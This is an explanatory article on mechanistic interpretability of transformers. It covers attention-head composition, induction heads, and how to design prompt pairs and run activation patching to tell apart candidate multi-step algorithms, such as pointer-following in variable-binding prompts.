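# Finding multi-step algorithms in transformers with activation patching and attention patterns

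## Transformers, attention heads and circuits

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how a trained neural network computes its answers, much as an engineer might recover source code from a compiled program. Most of this work is on transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. Some researchers study how a network answers questions that take several steps, and try to find which internal parts carry out each step.

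In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-2 small, an OpenAI language model from 2019, unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary". A person could find it by listing the names, crossing out the one that occurs twice and choosing the one that remains. GPT-2 small gave a higher probability to the correct name than to the repeated one in 99.3% of 100,000 examples. This score doesn't show whether the model follows the same steps.

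Researchers use two main tools to find multi-step algorithms in transformers. The first is activation patching, in which they copy an internal value from one run of the model into another and measure the change in the output. The second is the attention pattern, a table of how much each position in the text draws on each earlier position. Using either tool requires some knowledge of what a transformer contains.

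### Tokens, logits and the residual stream

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, the surname "Dursley" may split into "D", "urs" and "ley". The model turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers (12 in GPT-2 small). It then multiplies the vector at the last position by an unembedding matrix to give every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit. A softmax function converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

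Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which transforms the vector at one position without access to the others. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there, and Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, give the update in this form:

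$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

Here $x_i^{\ell}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, $a_i^{\ell}$ is the output of attention and $m_i^{\ell}$ is the output of the MLP. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. After the last layer, it equals the original token embedding plus all the attention and MLP outputs at that position.

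Since the logits are a linear function of the final vector, they split into one term per component as well. Let $u_A$ and $u_B$ be the unembedding vectors of the right answer and a chosen wrong one. A component that added the vector $c$ at the last position contributed $c \cdot (u_A - u_B)$ to the logit difference between the two answers. (Layer normalisation, which rescales the stream before each reading, complicates this a little: the split is exact only if one holds the final rescaling fixed.)

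The sum also means that components affect each other only through the stream. A later component multiplies the whole stream by its own weight matrix, so it reads only what earlier components wrote in the directions that matrix responds to. Attention heads often work in 64 or 128 dimensions of a much wider stream, so two heads can write to the same stream without interacting. The architecture allows every component to affect every later one, and researchers have to measure which of these connections the model uses.

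### What an attention head computes

The attention part of a layer consists of several heads that run in parallel, 12 per layer in GPT-2 small. Stack the residual streams of all positions into a matrix $X$ with one row per position. A head computes queries, keys and values,

$$Q = XW_Q, \qquad K = XW_K, \qquad V = XW_V,$$

and from these its output:

$$\text{head}(X) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right) V \, W_O$$

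The dot product of the query at position $i$ with the key at position $j$ is a score for how much $i$ reads from $j$. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of a query or key, keeps the scores from getting too large, and a mask rules out later positions. The softmax then turns the remaining scores in each row into positive weights that sum to one. These weights are the attention pattern. The head uses them to take a weighted average of the values, and the output matrix $W_O$ maps that average back to the width of the residual stream.

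Textbooks usually describe an attention layer as concatenating its heads' outputs and multiplying the result by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to multiplying each head's output by its own block of the matrix and adding the results, which is why we can speak of a single head's contribution. Most open-weight models, including Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen, now share one set of keys and values across a group of query heads. *PeekKV* (2026) shows that the attention output still splits exactly into per-head contributions in this design. However, changing a shared key or value affects every head in the group.

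$W_Q$ and $W_K$ appear only inside the softmax and determine which positions the head attends to, while $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what information it moves from those positions to its output. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this separation with a thought experiment in which they run the model once, record every attention pattern, and run it again with the patterns frozen. In a model that has only attention layers, the logits then become a linear function of the input tokens, so all the non-linearity comes from computing the attention patterns.

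The separation has a drawback that is visible in small models. In a one-layer model, a head that reads the earlier word "keep" may usefully make "mind" more likely after "in" and "bay" more likely after "at". The same head must then also make "bay" more likely after "in" and "mind" more likely after "at", because what it writes depends on the word it read, not on the current word.

### Why a chain of steps needs successive layers

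All heads in a layer read the residual stream before any of them writes to it, so a head cannot use the output of another head in the same layer. If one step produces a result at an earlier position and the next step has to fetch it, the fetching must happen in a later layer. MLPs add further steps, but only within a single position.

Elhage and colleagues found that a one-layer, attention-only transformer amounts to a table of which token tends to follow which, plus a collection of rules of the form "A occurred earlier and the current token is B, so C is likelier". Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved a limit for one particular task: find the last earlier occurrence of the current token and return the token that came after it. For an input of length $n$, a one-layer transformer needs

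$$h \cdot m \cdot p = \Omega(n),$$

where $h$ is the number of heads, $m$ the embedding dimension and $p$ the bits of precision. In words, this product must grow at least in proportion to the input. Two layers can manage with a constant number of heads, a constant dimension and about $\log n$ bits.

The proof uses an input in which marker slots alternate with answer bits. One marker slot contains a question mark, a second question mark ends the input, and the model must return the bit after the first one. With a single layer, the key and value of each answer bit depend only on that bit and its position, and the final query is always the same. The head therefore gets the same summary of the answer bits wherever the first question mark is, so the summary must encode every bit, which a small head can't do when the input is long. The theorem covers only this task, so it doesn't show that everything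 a person would do in steps needs several layers.

When a later head does use an earlier one's output, Elhage and colleagues call this composition, and it can enter through any of the head's three inputs. Take an attention-only model and a head in its second layer. The stream at position $i$ is $e_i + a_i$, the embedding plus whatever first-layer heads wrote there. With $M = W_Q W_K^{\top}$, the attention score between positions $i$ and $j$ (before scaling) expands to

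$$(e_i + a_i)\,M\,(e_j + a_j)^{\top} = e_i M e_j^{\top} + a_i M e_j^{\top} + e_i M a_j^{\top} + a_i M a_j^{\top}.$$

The term $e_i M e_j^{\top}$ depends on the two embeddings alone, as in a one-layer model. The rest come from composition:

- Query composition is the term $a_i M e_j^{\top}$. An earlier head has written at the reading position, which changes what the later head searches for.
- Key composition is the term $e_i M a_j^{\top}$. An earlier head has written at the source position, which changes what that position offers to be matched on.
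- Value composition leaves the score alone. An earlier head has written at the source position, and the later head copies that material onward as $a_j W_V W_O$.

The term $a_i M a_j^{\top}$ involves both the query and the key. Two heads joined by value composition behave like one "virtual" head whose attention pattern is the product of the two patterns. Query and key composition don't reduce to a single head like this, because they change which positions the later head attends to.

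*Talking Heads* (2024) gives examples from GPT-2 small. Head 3.0 (layer 3, head 0, counting from zero) attends from a repeated token to its earlier copy, and head 7.9 uses the result in computing its values. Head 7.9 is an inhibition head. Inhibition heads change the queries of later heads that copy names to the output, such as head 9.9, so that those heads attend less to the repeated name.

### The induction head, worked through

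The induction circuit, which continues a pattern that has occurred before, is the smallest well-understood example of two heads in sequence. For the input "Mr D urs ley Mr D", shortened from an example by Rai and colleagues, the continuation should be "urs".

| Position | Token | What the previous-token head writes there | Matches the query "preceded by D"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mr | nothing useful | no |
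| 2 | D | preceded by "Mr" | no |
| 3 | urs | preceded by "D" | yes |
| 4 | ley | preceded by "urs" | no |
| 5 | Mr | preceded by "ley" | no |
| 6 | D | preceded by "Mr" | no |

In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from every position to the one before it and copies the identity of the token there forward. In the second layer, the induction head attends from position 6, where the current token is "D". Its query matches keys that carry "preceded by D", and only position 3 has one. The head reads the value there, which encodes "urs", and raises the logit of "urs". This is key composition, because the decisive term in the score is $e_6 M a_3^{\top}$. The identity of the preceding token is an intermediate variable, a value the model must compute on the way to the answer.

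The procedure works the same way whatever the tokens are, so *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by its behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token, and it must raise that token's logit.

Real models are more complicated than the table shows. Elhage and colleagues first reported that the induction heads of a small two-layer model composed with a single first-layer head. They later found a bug in the code behind their composition diagram. In the corrected diagram, two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

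It is harder to determine how much large models depend on induction heads. Olsson and colleagues presented evidence that these heads account for most in-context learning, but they rated it as causal in small attention-only models and only correlational in large ones. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports an ablation on synthetic token sequences that set the output of all induction heads to zero. Models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters then predicted at chance level, and a 3-billion-parameter model did much worse than before but still better than chance. Removing the same number of other heads, chosen at random, did little harm. This is good evidence that induction heads matter for such sequences, but it does not identify the steps they carry out.

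### Circuits and algorithms

One can draw a transformer as a graph, with heads and MLPs as nodes and the connections between them as edges. Wang and colleagues use "circuit" to mean a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. An algorithm is a procedure with named intermediate variables and an order of steps. The induction example includes both a circuit and an algorithm, so the two are easy to confuse.

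*Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) describes a second way to build an induction head, using query composition. The first-layer head, at the final "D", attends to the earlier "D" and records its position, 2. The second-layer head uses this to attend from position 6 to the next position, 3, and outputs "urs", as in the first version. This needs position information in the residual stream, which some models do not keep there. Both versions fit the behavioural definition, but the intermediate variable in the first is a token identity stored at position 3, while in the second it is a position stored at position 6.

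An intervention would show whether the model matches on preceding tokens or on positions, which a list of important heads does not. If we swap what the first-layer head wrote at positions 3 and 4, "ley" will carry the mark "preceded by D". The model's answer should then change to "ley" if it matches on preceding tokens, and stay the same if it matches on positions.

A plausible algorithm for a task also doesn't reveal the circuit, because a model can solve the task without following those steps. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained tiny models on a symbolic version of the Mary-and-John task, with six names and a fixed template. A model with one layer and two heads got every case right, even though striking out the repeated name and then copying the other sounds like two steps in two layers. One head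 wrote roughly the sum of the two names and the other wrote roughly the correct name minus the wrong one, so the wrong name cancelled when the outputs were added. Adhikari concedes that the division between the heads is not clean. The model also trained on all 60 possible sequences, so its perfect score does not test generalisation, and the result is little evidence that GPT-2 small could handle English sentences this way.

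### Origins of the method

Language-model researchers took the idea of intervening on components from causal inference. Causal mediation analysis separates a treatment's direct effect from its effect through an intermediate variable. For instance, a drug may give patients headaches, and the aspirin they take for the headaches may also affect the disease. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues treated neurons and attention heads as the intermediate variables. In their worked example, the model gives "she" a probability of 22.4% and "he" 3.1% after "The nurse said that". Replacing "nurse" with "man" changes these probabilities to 2.4% and 31.5%. To measure how much of this shift runs through a component, they kept "nurse" in the prompt and set only that component to the value it takes with "man". In a related experiment on pronouns, intervening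 on 10 of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small matched the effect of intervening on all of them.

This swap is activation patching, though it was not called that. It located a bias in particular components but gave little information about the order in which they act.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, came closer to finding the order of the steps by using causal tracing. They gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", added random noise to the embeddings of the subject's name, and then restored single internal states to their original values. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring only the layer-15 state at the last token of the subject raised it by 8.7 points. MLPs had more effect than attention at that site, but attention mattered more at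 the end of the prompt. Meng and colleagues hypothesized that middle-layer MLPs recall facts about the subject and that attention in higher layers then copies them to the last token of the prompt.

Wang and colleagues extended the approach of Vig and colleagues from individual sites to the connections between them. Their method, path patching, replaces a component's output only along chosen routes. Working backwards from the logits of GPT-2 small, they found a circuit of 26 attention heads for the Mary-and-John task. To their knowledge, this was the largest attempt yet to explain a natural behaviour of a language model from end to end. They stated the three-step algorithm separately from the circuit and assigned groups of heads to its steps. However, they left the MLPs almost unexamined, and the circuit failed the hardest test they set for it. Researchers still use the task as a test case,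 as in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

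## Dividing the task into steps and building test prompts

Activation patching gives the analyst an effect size for each component, and it is easy to invent an explanation for these results after seeing them. Writing down candidate algorithms before running any experiments on the model helps guard against this. For each candidate, the analyst lists the intermediate variables, the order in which the model would have to compute them, and the token position where it could hold each one. A position receives information only from itself and earlier positions, so the layout of the prompt rules out some arrangements.

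### Two algorithms for following a pointer

For example, the prompt "x = 4, y = 9, a = x, b = y, a =" has the answer 4. The variable a points to x, and x has the value 4, so finding the answer takes two lookups. If every name, digit, equals sign and comma is one token, the prompt has 18 tokens. The 4 is at position 3, the 9 at position 7, the "x" of "a = x" at position 11 and the "y" of "b = y" at position 15. The model predicts the answer at position 18, the final "=".

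An eager algorithm computes the value of a at "a = x" and stores the result, 4, there for the query at the end to fetch. A lazy algorithm doesn't compute the value of a until the final position, where it fetches the name x and then looks up the value of x.

| | Eager algorithm | Lazy algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Positions 3, 7, 11 and 15 each receive the name to the left of their "="; position 18 receives "a" | The same |
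| Step 2 | Position 11 finds the position marked "x" and copies 4 from it; position 15 copies 9 in the same way | Position 18 finds the position marked "a" and copies the name x from it |
| Step 3 | Position 18 finds the position marked "a" and copies the 4 stored there | Position 18 finds the position marked "x" and copies the 4 there |
| Intermediate variable | The value of a, at position 11 | The name that a points to, at position 18 |

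Step 1 resembles what the previous-token head does in the induction circuit, except that the head in step 1 reads two tokens back instead of one. Nothing at position 11 indicates which variable the prompt will ask about, so the eager algorithm has to resolve b as well as a. Written this way, both algorithms need three attention layers, so counting layers doesn't distinguish them.

### Four prompts and what each pair reveals

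Patching requires a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour of interest, and a corrupted prompt, a matched version in which the answer or one of the steps differs. In the pointer task, the digits, the pointers or both can change, which gives four prompts including the original.

| Prompt | Answer | Value of a (eager, position 11) | Name that a points to (lazy, position 18) |
|---|---|---|---|
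| Clean: x = 4, y = 9, a = x, b = y, a = | 4 | 4 | x |
| Values swapped: x = 9, y = 4, a = x, b = y, a = | 9 | 9 | x |
| Pointers swapped: x = 4, y = 9, a = y, b = x, a = | 9 | 9 | y |
| Both swapped: x = 9, y = 4, a = y, b = x, a = | 4 | 4 | y |

Swapping the values reveals the components that carry the digit towards the answer, because patching any of them changes the output. However, a points to x in both prompts, so a head that fetches the name x writes the same thing in both runs and patching it changes nothing. An analyst who used only this pair would miss the first lookup of the lazy algorithm.

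If we swap the pointers instead, the heads that fetch the name do respond, and so does everything that depends on them, including the heads that deliver the digit. The heads that mark 4 as belonging to x don't respond, because the first two statements are the same in both prompts. This pair also guarantees a large effect at position 11 in the early layers under either algorithm, because both read the token there, which has changed from "x" to "y".

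The clean prompt and the one with both swaps have the same answer, so patching between them can't show which components restore a lost answer. But `a` has the value 4 in both prompts, while the name it points to changes from `x` to `y`. Copying the right activation from one prompt to the other can therefore distinguish the eager algorithm from the lazy one.

### Patching finds only what differs

The same limit applies to every pair of prompts. Let $h_c(p)$ be the output of component $c$ on prompt $p$. Patching from a prompt $p'$ replaces $h_c(p)$ with $h_c(p')$. If

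$$h_c(p') = h_c(p),$$

the patched run is identical to the original one and the measured effect is exactly zero, however much the model relies on $c$. A null result can therefore mean that the model doesn't use the component, or that the component does the same job on both prompts.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts of the model that deal with the landmark, while patching from an Italian translation locates the parts that represent the language. Neither patch would find a component that makes the model answer with a place, because all three prompts call for one. They also list corruptions for the Mary-and-John task. The examples below show only the three names, in the order they occur.

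| Change | Example | What it traces |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | John, Mary, John | |
| Replace one or more names, keeping the structure | Alice, Bob, Alice | Where the model represents the names |
| Change only the last name, so that the other person is now the answer | John, Mary, Mary | Both the name and the position of the answer |
| Exchange the two names throughout | Mary, John, Mary | The name of the answer, with its position fixed |
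| Change a name so that none occurs twice | John, Mary, Alice | Features of the task itself, such as the repetition |
| Change all the names | Alice, Bob, Charlie | All the relevant components |

(Heimersheim and Nanda describe the exchange of names as leaving each person's role unchanged, but their example and the property they list fit a change of roles, as given here.)

The choice of corruption can determine which heads an analyst finds. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) studied GPT-2 small. When they replaced the second mention of the repeated name with the other name and measured the logit difference, they detected only one of the three name mover heads, which copy the answer to the output. When they corrupted the first two names instead, almost every variant of the method detected all three. Their explanation is that the first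 change traces which name is the answer, or where it stands, whereas the second traces where the model processes the names themselves.

*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), which studies multiple-choice questions, describes the corrupted prompt as something that "essentially defines the task". Its experiments use one set of corruptions that changes the symbol of the correct option and another that changes its content. This matches the distinction between pointers and values.

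Heimersheim and Nanda recommend exploring with narrow changes to the prompts, because these isolate what each component responds to. They recommend a wide range of prompts for confirming a finished hypothesis. For the pointer task, a narrow change would swap two digits, while the prompts for confirming a hypothesis would vary the digits, names, pointers, statement order and queried variable.

### Shortcuts and the chance baseline

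With two chains, the prompt contains two digits. A model that has learned only to repeat some digit from the prompt is right half the time, so chance accuracy is 50%, and 60% or 70% is poor evidence of a two-step lookup. In a small sample, a guesser can score even higher by luck, getting 15 or more of 20 such prompts right about 2% of the time. Scoring the four prompts as a group, and counting the group only if all four answers are right, can reduce this problem. A model that guesses independently between the two digits then succeeds on one group in 16 on average.

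Scoring in groups also catches some rules that never follow a pointer. The rule "give the first digit" is right on the clean prompt and the one with swapped values but wrong on the other two, so it would get a perfect score on a test set made of only the first two.

Other shortcuts get all four prompts right. For instance, a model could check whether the third statement ends in "x" and answer with the first digit if so and the second digit if not, without matching variable names across statements. Swapping the first two statements exposes this shortcut, because the correct answer to "y = 9, x = 4, a = x, b = y, a =" is still 4 and the shortcut gives 9. A model could also ignore the query and always give the value of the variable assigned in the third statement, which fails when prompts ask for b. With two chains, a model could also rule out the digit that b leads to and answer with the other.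 Adding a third chain as a distractor makes ruling out one digit insufficient and lowers the chance baseline to one in three.

In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a 12-layer transformer on a larger version of this task and found that it learned a shortcut. Each program had 16 assignments and a query. The chain to the answer was one to four steps long, and other chains served as distractors, some of them branching off the correct one. Early in training, accuracy on unseen programs jumped from 12% to 56%. The model had mostly learned to output the number on the first line, or sometimes the second. This worked because the program generator favoured long chains, which tend to start near the top.

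The fully trained model was right more than 99.9% of the time, but it still used the first-line shortcut. On programs whose answer was on line 1, the first layers moved the number straight to the final position. The model used the general mechanism only on programs where the shortcut would have failed. A model with a nearly perfect score can therefore use two procedures, and averaging patching results over all programs would mix them. When Wu and colleagues patched individual heads, they used only programs whose answer came after line 2.

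### Checks before patching

The first check is accuracy on both the clean and the corrupted prompts, since there is little point in explaining how a model follows pointers if it usually gets the answer wrong. If the model still answers 4 after the pointers are swapped, the two runs lack the contrast the analyst wants to trace. *Failure by Interference* (2025), on closing the right number of parentheses in code, describes a filter that kept corrupted prompts only if the model gave the original answer a lower score than the new one.

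An explanation built from filtered prompts covers only the inputs that passed. This matters more on hard tasks, such as the propositional logic problems in *A Implies B* (2024), which the models answered correctly only 70% to 86% of the time. An analyst should report how many prompts the filter removed and check whether the removed prompts have something in common, such as a particular order of statements.

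The two prompts should also have the same number of tokens. If a corrupted prompt replaces 9 with a number that splits into two tokens, every later token shifts by one, and patching position 11 inserts the activation of an equals sign where the "x" was. Even if two changes in length cancel out, the tokens between them are misaligned. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025), which studies how a model learns a task from examples in its prompt, requires the same number of tokens in every input and every output of those examples. Reordering statements keeps the length the same, but position 3 may now hold a digit from another chain. Wu and colleagues therefore chose positions by their role in the chain, such as the right-hand side of its second statement, instead of by a fixed index.

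Corrupted prompts should also resemble text that the model can process normally. Zhang and Nanda compared replacing tokens with adding random noise to their embeddings, as Meng and colleagues did in causal tracing. On clean Mary-and-John sentences, the name mover heads gave the correct name 0.58 of their attention on average. Replacing a token preserved this pattern but swapped the names' roles. Adding noise split the attention between the names, at 0.26 and 0.21, so it had disrupted the mechanism as well as removing the information.

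The method of corruption also affected the evidence on factual recall in GPT-2 XL. With noise, the effect of MLPs peaked clearly around layer 16 at the last subject token. This peak was two to five times as high as the one with token replacement, which hardly stood out. Zhang and Nanda don't claim that the noise result is false, and they found sharper peaks with replacement on some arithmetic tasks in another model. They recommend replacement wherever matching tokens exist.

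Finally, the analyst sets aside some prompts for testing the finished explanation. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes the MIB benchmark for interpretability methods, in which every training, validation and test input comes with a fixed corrupted version, so all entrants use the same contrasts. However, held-out prompts from the same generator share its biases. In Wu and colleagues' study, the model's early shortcuts reached 56% accuracy even on unseen programs. For the pointer task, it would be better to hold out whole types of prompt, such as those with new variable names or a statement order that the analyst never used while searching.

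The model may still be using one algorithm even if different sets of prompts lead to different heads. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) kept a copying task fixed and varied only how common the tokens were in the training data. An automated search returned different circuits for common and rare tokens, but connections found with one frequency group also worked for the others. Even repeated searches with equally common tokens gave different circuits.

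### Algorithms stated in advance for language models

*A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) contrasts an eager and a lazy algorithm that pretrained models might use. In its example, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. The prompt then swaps the contents of R and S and asks what is in R. Under the eager algorithm, "global state update", the model stores the new contents of both boxes right after the swap. Under the lazy one, "retrieval conditioned rebinding", the model keeps the original pairs and applies the swap when it retrieves the answer. Suppose we number the boxes in order of mention and swap the contents of boxes $i$ and $j$. Under the lazy hypothesis, a question about box $i$ retrieves the object originally paired with box $j$, and vice versa. A question about any other box retrieves that box's own object.

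The intermediate variable is thus a box number at the question, whereas the eager hypothesis has an object stored at the swap.

Oh and Demberg built one set of prompt pairs that differed only in the objects, and another that differed in which position held the answer. They patched only the attention patterns of certain heads. When the answer's position changed, patching one group of heads raised the logit of the object at the new position by 6.79. When the objects changed, patching raised the new object's logit by only 0.26. The large effect is good evidence that these heads select a position. The small effect adds less evidence, because an attention pattern can't easily introduce an object that isn't in the prompt.

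Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, wrote down an expected result for each hypothesis. Their prompts describe seven boxes, list operations such as "Remove the jar from Box 2", and end by asking about one box. They used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property from an activation. If the model builds up the whole state as it reads, probes on the last token should recover the location of every object. If it gathers information only about the queried box, those probes should fail while probes for that box succeed. In CodeLlama-13B, for objects mentioned in the prompt, the whole-state probes stayed below 0.3 accuracy, with chance at about 0.12. Probes for the queried box reached nearly 0.9, with chance at about 0.5.

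This favours the lazy account, but how strongly depends on which positions were probed. The eager algorithm for the pointer task stores its results at positions 11 and 15, so failing to find the values of both a and b at the last token wouldn't be evidence against it. Tang and colleagues also probed the phrases describing the operations and couldn't recover the updated contents there either, which makes their case much stronger.

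In *Position*, Eberle, McGee and colleagues (2025) argue that this kind of work should become a priority. They say interpretability research has concentrated on low-level circuits, often without clear hypotheses, and should instead combine top-down hypotheses about algorithms with bottom-up tests. Their case study used Llama-3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The prompt described a small building whose rooms connect in a tree, and the model answered yes or no about a path from the lobby to a goal room.

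The candidates included two standard search algorithms: breadth-first search, which visits every room one step away before going further, and depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end before trying another. Eberle and colleagues assumed that each layer might carry out one step. They took the two room tokens with the most similar activations in each layer as that layer's step, then compared the sequence with every possible run of the two algorithms. Even with gaps allowed between matching layers, on average only 18% of the steps matched for breadth-first search and 24% for depth-first search. In the smaller model, the final token gave significantly more attention to rooms on the correct path in 14 of 32 layers, and to rooms on the wrong path in three. Eberle and colleagues suggest that attention moves gradually towards the correct path without an exhaustive search.

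The low match is only weak evidence against the two search algorithms, because it depends on the assumptions that a layer corresponds to a step and that similar room tokens reveal that step. A model that searched at the final position, as in the lazy algorithm, might not produce this similarity. The attention and similarity measurements were also made without intervening on the model, so they can't show which of these patterns the answer depends on.

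An analyst can also omit the right algorithm from the candidates. Earlier work on short lists had supported the view that a model retrieves one of several paired items by its place in the list. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) added two candidates, each with one intermediate variable. The first prompt was "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea", with a question about Tim, so the answer without a patch is "tea". The second was "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea", with a question about Ann. The researchers copied the activation at the last position from the second run into the first. The answer should become "jam" if the activation holds the place in the list, "second", "ale" if it holds the name "Ann", and "pie" if it holds a direct pointer to "pie".

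In longer lists of 20 groups, each linking three items instead of two, the place variable accounted for the behaviour of Gemma 2 2B near the beginning and end, but for only about 20% of it in the middle, where the other two variables also contributed. A test on two or three groups would not have shown this. The prompts also left one ambiguity. Because "pie" is the correct answer to the second question, the patch could simply have copied an answer the model had already computed, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues needed a further experiment to rule this out.

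## Activation patching

Once the analyst has a pair of prompts, activation patching can find the activations that carry the difference between them.

### The procedure and its score

Take the clean prompt "x = 4, y = 9, a = x, b = y, a =", with the answer 4, and the version with swapped pointers, "x = 4, y = 9, a = y, b = x, a =", with the answer 9. The analyst then does the following:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and cache (save) its activations.
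2. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
3. Run the model on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one activation with its cached clean value. All later components then work from the altered residual stream.
4. Measure how far the output has moved towards the clean one.
5. Sweep over the model by repeating steps 3 and 4 for every activation of interest.

The usual measure is the logit difference, which here is the logit of 4 minus the logit of 9. Zhang and Nanda normalise it so that results from different prompts are comparable:

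$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}}$$

Suppose the logit difference is +3 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and +1.5 in the patched run. The score is then (1.5 + 3)/(3 + 3) = 0.75. A score of 0 means the patch left the logit difference unchanged, and a score of 1 means it fully restored the clean logit difference. A negative score means the patch pushed the model further towards the wrong answer. The scores of different components can add up to more than 1. For example, if one head passes the digit to another, both can score 0.75, because patching either one delivers the same information.

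A score of 0.5 can be misleading. If a patch damaged the model so badly that it had no preference between 4 and 9, the logit difference would be 0 and the score would be (0 + 3)/6 = 0.5. Nanda points out in *Attribution Patching* that setting all the logits to zero has this effect when the two prompts are symmetric. It therefore helps to look at the two logits separately. A patch that delivers the right digit should raise the logit of 4, whereas a patch that only damages the model may just lower the logit of 9.

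The score is also unstable when the clean and corrupted outputs are close together, because the denominator is then small. Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, give an example in which they tested a whole circuit in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on a multiple-choice question. They measured the probability of the correct option minus the average probability of the wrong ones. This was −0.04 for the model on the original question, −0.16 on the corrupted question and 0.10 for the circuit, which gave a normalised score of 2.15. They propose a bounded score instead:

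$$1 - \min\left(\left|\frac{\text{clean} - \text{circuit}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}}\right|,\ 1\right)$$

This gives the same circuit a score of 0, because its output was further from the model's clean output than the corrupted output was.

### Denoising and noising

The steps above describe denoising, in which the analyst patches clean activations into the corrupted run. In noising, the analyst patches corrupted activations into the clean run and looks for patches that break the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda describe denoising as a test of whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising as a test of whether it is necessary to maintain it.

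These tests can give opposite results. Suppose component C computes its output from components A and B, and only C directly affects the answer. A and B are both 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run.

| Patch | If C = A AND B | If C = A OR B |
|---|---|---|
| Denoise A, so A = 1 and B = 0 | C stays at 0, no effect | C becomes 1, behaviour restored |
| Noise A, so A = 0 and B = 1 | C becomes 0, behaviour broken | C stays at 1, no effect |

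Patching B gives the same results as patching A, and patching C changes the answer in every case. Patching one component at a time therefore misses A and B when denoising the AND circuit and when noising the OR circuit.

The pointer task can contain an AND gate. Suppose the corrupted prompt changes every name and digit, as in "u = 7, v = 2, c = u, d = v, c =". Under the lazy algorithm, the final position must hold the name x, and position 3 must hold the digit 4 marked as belonging to x. If we restore only the name at the final position, the model searches for x in a prompt that doesn't contain it. If we restore only position 3, the model still searches for u. Neither patch alone restores the answer 4, although noising either activation in the clean run would make the model answer incorrectly.

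With swapped pointers, position 3 holds the same thing in both runs, so restoring the name x at the final position is enough. This is another reason to explore with narrow changes. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, narrow changes make denoising more sensitive and noising, which tends to flag too much, less sensitive.

Two heads form an OR gate if both copy the 4 to the final position and either one alone is enough to make it the top answer. Noising only one of them leaves the answer unchanged. It usually still lowers the logit difference, because the heads' contributions add up, unless a later head compensates for the loss (self-repair).

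Running both tests can still miss components. Suppose the behaviour requires (A AND B) OR D. Denoising reveals D but neither A nor B. Noising reveals none of them, because D still produces the behaviour when A or B is corrupted, and A and B together still produce it when D is corrupted. To find A and B, the analyst would have to patch several components at once, and the number of combinations grows quickly.

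The OR gate also shows that a component can restore a behaviour without being necessary for it. Denoising A restores the answer, but the model would still produce it without A because B is enough. Even a component that is both sufficient and necessary may perform only the last step of the computation. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two steps. A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". With random words as the corrupted prompt, noising reveals the head, the neuron and both word embeddings. Denoising reveals only the neuron, because its cached output already includes the head's contribution, so the patched run does not need the head.

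### The order of the search

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with large pieces of the model and moving to smaller ones. The largest useful piece is the residual stream at one layer and one position. Patching every such piece in a 12-layer model on the 18-token pointer prompt takes 216 runs.

Some results are predictable. With swapped pointers, the score at position 11 starts near 1, since restoring the "x" there is enough to make the answer 4. After the last layer, the score at the final position must be 1, because the model's answer comes from that position. The informative result is the layer at which the score drops at position 11 and rises at position 18.

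In GPT-2 small, Nanda ran this sweep on the Mary-and-John task, changing the second mention of the repeated name. The effect stayed at that name through the early layers, then moved to the last token around layers 7 and 8, where Wang and colleagues had found the inhibition heads. It did not pass through any position in between. Nanda warns that the sweep tracks where the information is but doesn't show what the model has computed from it. The same pattern would appear if the heads copied the repeated name itself to the last token and the model worked out what to do with it there.

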